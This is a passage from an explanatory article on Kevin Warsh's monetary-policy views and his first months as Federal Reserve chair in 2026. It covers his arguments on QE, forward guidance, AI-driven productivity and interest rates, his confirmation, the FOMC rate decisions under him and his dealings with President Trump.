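Defenders of QE reply that it also created jobs, and that people who would otherwise have been out of work usually own few shares. Bernanke estimated in 2012 that the first two rounds had added more than two million jobs. The effect on government spending is also less clear than Warsh suggested. The federal deficit fell from almost 9 percent of the economy in 2010 to about 2.5 percent in 2015, although the Fed bought bonds for most of that time. Inflation also stayed low. His argument is much stronger for the pandemic years, when Congress spent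 heavily and the Fed was still buying bonds in early 2022, with inflation above 7 percent.

Warsh had a different complaint about forward guidance. Once policymakers publish a forecast, he said, they "can become prisoners of their own words", because changing course means admitting a mistake. He accepted guidance in a crisis but saw little role for it in normal times. He also dismissed "data dependence", the habit of waiting for the latest official figures, since statisticians later revise many of them. A central bank that gives few forecasts and plays down new data needs some other way to show investors how it will react. Warsh did not supply one in the lecture, which he called "more political treatise than how-to-guide".

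He also accused the Fed of taking on political causes. It joined an international network of central banks on climate change in late 2020 and left in January 2025, after the politics in Washington changed. In August 2020 it redefined maximum employment as a "broad-based and inclusive goal", which Warsh took to mean that it would accept higher inflation to help particular groups find work. He said those groups then suffered most from the inflation.

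The Fed's reversal on climate supports his view that it had followed fashion. His account of inflation is less convincing. According to the Hoover Institution, he said at one of its events in 2025 that inflation is a choice made by central bankers, not an inevitable result of outside events such as pandemics. Yet inflation passed 10 percent in Britain and the euro area in 2022, and the Fed's new definition of employment cannot explain that. Large government spending and bond purchases on both sides of the Atlantic might explain part of it, as might higher energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine.

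Warsh said he strongly supported the Fed's independence in setting interest rates, but did not think it extended to bank regulation. He thought the Fed's own conduct was putting its independence at risk. Whether or not Warsh intended it, this argument was convenient in April 2025 for President Trump, who wanted to replace the Fed's chair.

### Artificial intelligence and lower rates

In the November article Warsh made a new argument for lower rates. He predicted that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force", slowing the rise in prices. He also said the Fed should drop its forecast of weak growth and inflation of about 2.8 percent, which is 40 percent above its target.

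The argument depends on productivity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that wages grow by 3.5 percent a year and productivity by 1.5 percent. Labor cost per unit of output then rises by about 2 percent, the difference between the two. If AI raises productivity growth to 2.5 percent and wages grow as before, labor cost per unit rises by only about 1 percent. Companies that face competition will pass some of the saving on to customers. Inflation falls, and the Fed can set a lower interest rate than it otherwise could.

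In the same article, Warsh blamed inflation on government spending and money creation, and rejected the idea that high pay and fast growth cause it. On this view, AI would help because the same amount of money would be spent on more goods, not because labor costs would fall.

He also claimed that one extra percentage point of productivity growth would double living standards within a generation. This is true if growth rises from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year, which would double output per hour in 28 years instead of 47. At one percent a year, doubling would take about 70 years.

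If wage growth also speeds up, to 4.5 percent, labor cost per unit again rises by 2 percent and the gain in the illustration disappears. Warsh expected workers to be better off, but that does not require bigger raises, because a 3.5 percent raise buys more when prices rise more slowly.

Timing is a harder problem for Warsh, because companies have to build data centers and buy equipment before most of the productivity gains arrive. This spending pushes up demand for workers, electricity and credit. People who expect higher incomes may also borrow and spend more now. Both effects tend to raise the interest rate that keeps inflation stable, so a real AI boom could require higher rates for several years. MarketWatch's *Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform* (2026), republished by the Cato Institute, supported his reforms but called his answer to inflation a trap because so much of his case for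 rate cuts rested on a predicted boom.

Warsh himself had been more cautious before November 2025, when he wanted the Fed to plan around his own forecast. In 2006 he told senators that policymakers could hardly rely on productivity gains continuing, and in April 2025 he called near-term forecasting a distraction for the Fed.

### A smaller balance sheet and lower rates

Warsh's other argument for rate cuts concerned the Fed's balance sheet. He wrote that the Fed could shrink it significantly and that the "largesse can be redeployed in the form of lower interest rates" for households and smaller businesses. If bond purchases push long-term rates down, selling bonds, or letting them mature without replacing them, should push long-term rates up and slow the economy. The Fed could offset this by cutting its overnight rate. Many small companies and people with credit card debt would pay less because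 their loans follow short-term rates, while owners of bonds and shares would lose some of the support they had been getting from the Fed.

The logic is sound, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Bernanke cited estimates that QE2 lowered ten-year rates by less than half a percentage point, in a smaller economy than today's. A balance-sheet reduction of similar size might therefore leave room for only a modest cut in the overnight rate. It could also hurt some of the households Warsh wanted to help, because fixed mortgage rates follow long-term rates more closely than they follow the overnight rate. The economist Nouriel Roubini wrote that Warsh's policy positions would almost certainly backfire if he put them into practice (Roubini, in *Kevin Warsh Is in for a Rude Awakening*).

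### Did the hawk turn dove to win the job?

The Washington Times (2026) wrote that Warsh turned dovish in 2025, as he became a contender for Powell's job. The dates mostly fit this account. President Donald Trump had considered Warsh for chair in 2017, before choosing Powell, and for Treasury secretary in late 2024, according to Fox Business' *Who is Kevin Warsh, Trump's pick to succeed Jerome Powell*. By the time of the April 2025 lecture, Trump had reportedly discussed firing Powell and replacing him with Warsh, Reuters noted in *Former Fed governor Warsh says US central bank should change its ways* (Canepa, 2025).

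In the lecture, Warsh criticized almost everything about the Fed but did not call for lower rates. By July, Trump was loudly demanding cuts, and Warsh was competing with Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, to become Fed chair. On 17 July Warsh said that a first rate cut would be a step toward "regime change" at the Fed, according to notes by investingLive (2025). Trump said in August that he had narrowed the search to three people. In November, before Trump had chosen, Warsh published his article on AI, in which he also praised the administration's taxes, deregulation and "admiration for individual achievement".

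Economic news does not explain the change between April and July. Unemployment stayed just above 4 percent, and consumer price inflation rose from 2.3 percent in April to 2.7 percent in June, so a policymaker worried mainly about inflation had slightly less reason to cut rates in July than in April.

Warsh himself argued that higher productivity and a smaller balance sheet would let the Fed cut rates without giving up on controlling inflation. His support for a smaller balance sheet fits his record, since he had opposed further bond purchases since 2010. He had also opposed higher rates before. In December 2018, he and Druckenmiller publicly urged the Fed to stop raising them. Powell was already chair by then, so the job was not open, but Trump was making the same demand.

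Warsh probably believed what he wrote about the balance sheet, with the contest affecting when he began to link it to rate cuts. The dates alone cannot establish his motives. *Is Kevin Warsh a Dove or a Hawk?* (Brooks, 2026) notes that the FOMC under him voted unanimously to raise rates on 16 September 2026, so he did not simply cut them once he had the job.

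## Nomination, confirmation and first months as Fed chair, 2026

### The selection

Trump chose Jerome Powell over Warsh for Fed chair in 2017 and came to regret it, because he blamed Powell for keeping interest rates too high. At a White House ceremony in January 2020, he told Warsh in front of the guests that he would have been very happy with him.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ran the search for Powell's successor in the second half of 2025. He started with eleven candidates, and the four finalists were Warsh, Hassett, the Fed governor Christopher Waller, and Rick Rieder, who oversaw bond investments at the fund manager BlackRock. All four had called for lower rates, so Warsh's argument about AI probably kept him in the contest without setting him apart. Hassett looked like the favorite in early December, but he worked for Trump, and bond investors worried that he would cut rates to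 please the president. In mid-January Trump said he would rather keep Hassett at the White House, and on 30 January 2026 he announced Warsh as his choice.

By then a Justice Department investigation of Powell had become an obstacle to the nomination. On 11 January Powell had revealed that the department was investigating him over his testimony to Congress about renovating the Fed's headquarters. He called the investigation a pretext for punishing the Fed over interest rates. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, said he would oppose any Fed nominee until the case was over. Republicans held 13 of the Banking Committee's 24 seats, so if Tillis joined the Democrats the committee would split 12 to 12 and the nomination would stall. Tillis was not running for reelection, so Trump had little leverage over him. According to the Associated Press report *Warsh likely to side with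 financial markets over Trump* (Rugaber, 2026), the Justice Department eventually dropped the investigation. Tillis then let the nomination go ahead.

### The hearing and the votes

The committee questioned Warsh on 21 April. Senators asked whether he would be independent of Trump, who had written in December that "anybody that disagrees with me" would never be Fed chairman. They also asked about his assets of more than $100 million. A Fed chair's words can move the price of almost any investment, and the Fed bars its policymakers from buying individual shares or holding individual bonds. Warsh's work for Duquesne added to the concern about his assets.

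At the hearing, Warsh pledged that the Fed would focus more narrowly on stable prices and maximum employment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Warsh’s task forces are set to transform the Fed* (2026). The pledge addressed the complaint that the Fed had strayed into politics. It did little to reassure senators who feared that he would give way to Trump on interest rates, which would remain central to the Fed's work even under a narrower focus.

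The committee approved him by 13 votes to 11. The full Senate confirmed him as a governor by 51 to 45 on 12 May and as chair by 54 to 45 the next day. That was the narrowest margin for any Fed chair. The previous narrowest was 56 to 26, for Janet Yellen in 2014.

Powell stayed on as a Fed governor after Warsh became chair. His term as governor runs to January 2028, and by staying he prevented Trump from filling another seat (ABC News, *Trump says Federal Reserve chair Warsh reached out to praise economic growth*, 2026, an Associated Press report).

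### June: a quieter Fed and five task forces

Warsh had campaigned for the job by arguing that the Fed could lower rates. Between his nomination and the summer, the war with Iran sharply raised gasoline prices. By July, inflation on the Fed's preferred measure was 3.7 percent, up from 2.3 percent in April 2025. Excluding food and energy, it was still 3.3 percent, according to Rugaber.

At Warsh's first meeting as chair, in June, the FOMC left its target for the federal funds rate at 3½ to 3¾ percent (CBS News, *Federal Reserve holds interest rates steady amid resurgent inflation*, 2026). The main changes were in communication, with the committee issuing a shorter statement than usual and Warsh withholding his own projection from the dot plot, the quarterly chart of where each policymaker expects interest rates to go. The other policymakers still submitted theirs.

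On 17 June Warsh also announced five task forces, which he called "central to the broad conduct of monetary policy". According to the Washington Examiner's *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed* (2026), they cover the Fed's communications, its balance sheet, the data it relies on, productivity and jobs, and its inflation framework. He had discussed most of these subjects in his 2025 lecture. He later said that the groups' recommendations would not affect current rate decisions.

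### July, Jackson Hole and the "hall of mirrors"

The committee left rates unchanged again in late July, and Warsh gave little explanation at his press conference. Investors pushed up long-term interest rates. By mid-September the ten-year Treasury rate had reached 5 percent for the first time in three years, Rugaber reported, and mortgage rates had risen too, although the Fed had not changed its own rate.

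This episode is the best evidence for the objection that silence unsettles markets. If investors cannot tell how the Fed will respond to inflation, they ask for a higher return in case it responds too weakly. But silence was probably only part of the cause. Long-term rates kept rising after Warsh explained himself at length in August, which suggests investors wanted a rate increase more than an explanation. Diane Swonk, chief economist at the accounting firm KPMG, told Rugaber that "a hike now could lower long-term rates later."

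Warsh gave his explanation on 28 August at the Kansas City Reserve Bank's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. In *How Will Markets Trade the Fed?*, the economist Brooks (2026) thinks the rise in Treasury rates left Warsh no choice but to sound tough on inflation. In the speech, *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) also made his fullest case against forward guidance, which he had helped to introduce during the financial crisis.

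He argued mainly that guidance creates a "hall-of-mirrors problem". If the Fed says it expects to keep rates low for a year, investors who believe it buy bonds, and long-term rates stay low. Fed officials then take those low rates as a sign that investors are not worried about inflation, when the rates mostly show that investors believed the Fed. Because each side reassures the other, both may miss a change in the economy. Warsh said that people without financial assets suffer most from the resulting mistakes, through higher prices or lost jobs.

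Warsh cited Eric Engstrom, a Fed economist who found in 2026 that investors and forecasters move away too slowly from the Fed's old projections, which leads to predictable errors. Warsh also cited Christina and David Romer, who concluded from the inflation of 2021 that forward guidance can stop a central bank from reacting quickly.

Both findings are evidence against promises and published forecasts. They are weaker evidence against telling the public how the Fed would respond if inflation rose or unemployment jumped, because a conditional plan leaves the Fed free to change course. Warsh rejected that too, saying economists do not understand the economy well enough to rely on a formula such as a Taylor rule, which sets the interest rate according to inflation and how far the economy is running above or below its capacity. But a central bank can describe roughly how it would react without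 adopting a formula. Silence would not end the hall-of-mirrors problem either, since, as Warsh conceded, investors "will always try to anticipate what we will do next".

### The seven principles

Warsh offered seven principles in place of guidance:

- The Fed should use current, accurate data and look for trends, because old news is easily mistaken for what is happening now.
- Its job is to keep demand in line with supply, but it can observe only economic activity and has to infer supply, so its judgment will be imprecise.
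- The 2 percent inflation goal is "a firm, fixed target", and inflation does not return to it automatically.
- The Fed is also responsible for maximum employment, which does not conflict with stable prices over the medium term.
- Short-term interest rates are its main tool. It should use others, such as bond purchases, sparingly outside a crisis.
- The amount of money that the Fed and the banks create affects prices.
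- A quieter Fed is better able to meet its goals.

Investors could learn something about his priorities from these, but very little about the next decision. His account of the economy was more useful to them. He found that prices had risen by more than 3 percent in a year in 54 percent of the 199 categories of goods and services in the Fed's preferred price index. The usual share in the two decades before the pandemic was 32 percent. This made it hard to blame inflation on gasoline alone. With unemployment at 4.1 percent and credit easy to get, he said the Fed should focus mainly on prices.

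Warsh also said that policymakers had "work to do" unless they were confident that underlying inflation was moving toward 2 percent "clearly and at sufficient speed". He said he was committed to "a discipline, not to a decision", but inflation was plainly not meeting that standard, and economists told Rugaber that he had left himself little choice but to raise rates. The speech therefore served largely as forward guidance, although Warsh had jokingly asked his audience not to call it that.

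### The September rise and the October split

On 16 September the FOMC voted 12 to 0 to raise its target range to 3¾ to 4 percent (Rogers, 2026, *Fed under Warsh hands down unanimous September rate decision*). It was the first increase in three years. Policymakers' projections pointed to another before the end of 2026. They also pointed to no cuts through 2027, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike*.

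The agreement ended on 28 October, when the committee left rates unchanged and two members voted for a quarter-point rise: Lisa Cook, a governor whom Trump had tried to fire, and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Reserve Bank. According to *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026), it was the first time in 34 years that a governor and a Reserve Bank president had dissented together. A governor and a Reserve Bank president also dissented in October 2025, but one wanted a larger cut and the other wanted none.

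Warsh argued in October that the September rate increase was starting to work. Credit had tightened for some businesses and households, and investors were becoming choosier. He wanted more information before going further, though he acknowledged that energy prices were rising again and said he was "unwilling and unable" to call financial conditions tight. The decision to wait came six days before the midterm elections. It is less likely to have been meant to help the president's party given the September increase, which also came during the campaign and was much less welcome to Trump.

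At the same press conference, Warsh announced that one FOMC meeting in the fall of 2027 will deal only with long-term strategy. He does not expect it to include a vote on rates or a policy statement, and he expects two such meetings in 2028. Central Banking's headline, *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026), is slightly misleading, because the FOMC will still meet eight times a year. Warsh is cutting only the number of meetings that set rates, to seven in 2027 and six in 2028.

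The idea resembles his advice to the Bank of England, which was meant to protect open discussion from the pressure of an imminent vote. The drawback is a longer wait between decisions. The committee now meets about every six and a half weeks, so skipping one vote leaves a gap of roughly three months. The committee can call an extra meeting in an emergency, but investors might take that as a sign of alarm.

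### Artificial intelligence

As chair, Warsh has remained optimistic about AI but no longer cites it as a reason to cut rates immediately. He told a House committee that AI was "perhaps the most significant change in our economy in my adult lifetime", FedScoop reported. He said it would bring more work and higher wages if it followed the pattern of earlier technologies, although he thought this change was probably bigger.

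Warsh gave the subject to the task force on productivity and jobs. Its leaders, listed in the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026), are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma, and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at the AI company Anthropic. SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force* describes Jones as an expert on AI, population growth and innovation. Warsh told the House members that he wanted views from outside the Fed, and these three know the industry well. But they all work for companies that build AI or invest in it, so none is an obvious choice to argue that the gains will be small or slow. The task force advises the Fed and has no say over interest rates.

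At Jackson Hole, Warsh mostly asked questions. He asked whether and when AI would raise productivity across the economy, whether it would help workers or compete with them, and whether future models would need even more investment or less than before. He also asked who would collect the profits. AI labs, chipmakers, energy producers and cloud companies might take most of them at first, with other businesses and consumers benefiting later. He also raised the price of tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. The best models might become increasingly expensive while the price of older ones fell almost to the cost of running them.

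He went further on 16 November, when he opened the task force's conference in San Francisco. By then he was calling the technology "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump had signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to use that term. Warsh said that SI might differ from earlier technologies by speeding up the production of new ideas. A machine that makes workers faster raises output once, but if SI also keeps increasing the rate at which people find better methods, the economy could keep growing faster than its long-run average.

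The Fed's staff had begun to work through three scenarios, which Stan (2026), in *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown*, summarized:

| Scenario | Growth | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and owners share the gains | Persistently above average | Close to full employment |
| AI replaces workers | Above average | Unemployment rises |
| AI disappoints investors | Share prices fall and the economy slows | Unemployment rises, then the economy recovers without the productivity gains |

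Warsh said these outcomes were illustrations and that another would probably prove more accurate. He also warned that AI "empowers all, including bad actors", and said the Fed was thinking about weaknesses in critical infrastructure (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). He said of the use of AI that "humans must be the deciders".

Warsh did not mention inflation, though his colleagues were worried about it. Several had said the week before that building data centers was raising prices, according to Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*. The builders need enormous quantities of chips, electronic components, copper and electricity, and other manufacturers have to compete for them, which makes phones and computers more expensive. Smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace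 on record.

Warsh's own figures support these colleagues. In August he said that business investment in equipment and intangible assets such as software had grown by about 9 percent in a year, and that the AI buildout probably accounted for more than half of the growth in capital spending in 2026. This investment was therefore already adding to demand when he was still asking when the productivity gains would come.

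Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said AI could push interest rates up even after the data centers were finished. If AI permanently speeds up productivity growth, companies will see more projects worth funding and will want to borrow more. Their competition for funds would raise rates even if inflation fell. This challenges the core of Warsh's 2025 argument, that lower inflation would leave room for lower rates. Both effects could occur together, and nobody yet knows which would be larger. With inflation well above 2 percent, Warsh has not had to rely on either in his decisions.

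### Relations with Trump

Trump called for lower rates throughout the summer. Before the September meeting, he wrote that high rates put the country at an unfair disadvantage and that "I won't allow that to happen" (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *As Wall Street shifts expectations towards a Fed rate hike*). Hassett, still his economic adviser, predicted that Trump would be unhappy about an increase but would "defend the independence of Kevin Warsh above all". When the Fed raised rates, Trump criticized the decision but blamed the committee and said Warsh was not at fault, an exception he had not made for Powell.

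Trump also talks to Warsh more often than he did to Powell, who rarely spoke to him and usually only when Trump insisted. He repeatedly called Warsh for advice on Iran, AI and the economy, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's direct calls with Fed Chair Warsh revive independence concerns*. Trump also said he had spoken to Warsh before the September vote, AFP's *'In our lane'* (2026) reported.

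In November the Washington Post found that Warsh's official records did not show conversations that Trump had described. Raw Story's *Mystery swirls over Trump's secret calls with Fed chair* (2026) reported that Democrats had demanded an explanation and Warsh had not given one. Trump may have exaggerated, or the records may be incomplete. The rate increase is good evidence that the calls did not decide the September vote, but without a reliable record outsiders cannot tell what the two men discussed.

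On 3 December, six days before the next rate decision, Trump said Warsh had phoned him that morning to praise the economy, saying he had "never seen an economy like this ever before". Trump joked that "the bad part" was that Warsh would now say rates had to rise. ABC News reported that the Fed declined to comment, so Trump's is the only account of the call. If it is accurate, Warsh was flattering a president who was pressing him to cut rates, and Powell had avoided such flattery. Trump also blamed the pressure for higher rates on "inflation yips" (Miller, 2026, *Trump calls out Fed's ‘inflation yips,’ says strong economy demands lower rates*). In golf, the yips are a sudden loss of nerve over an easy putt.

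As of 6 December, almost everyone expected the Fed to raise rates anyway. All 93 economists in a Reuters poll predicted a quarter-point increase on 9 December, to a range of 4 to 4¼ percent, and 52 of them expected at least one more, according to International Business Times' *A Fed Rate Hike Is Widely Expected Next Week* (2026). The financial commentator Mark Hamrick noted that markets put the chance of a December increase at about 96 percent, although employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November. Brooks also expected the increase but thought it would be a mistake. He compared it with December 2018, when the Fed raised rates, share prices fell sharply and the Fed soon reversed course.
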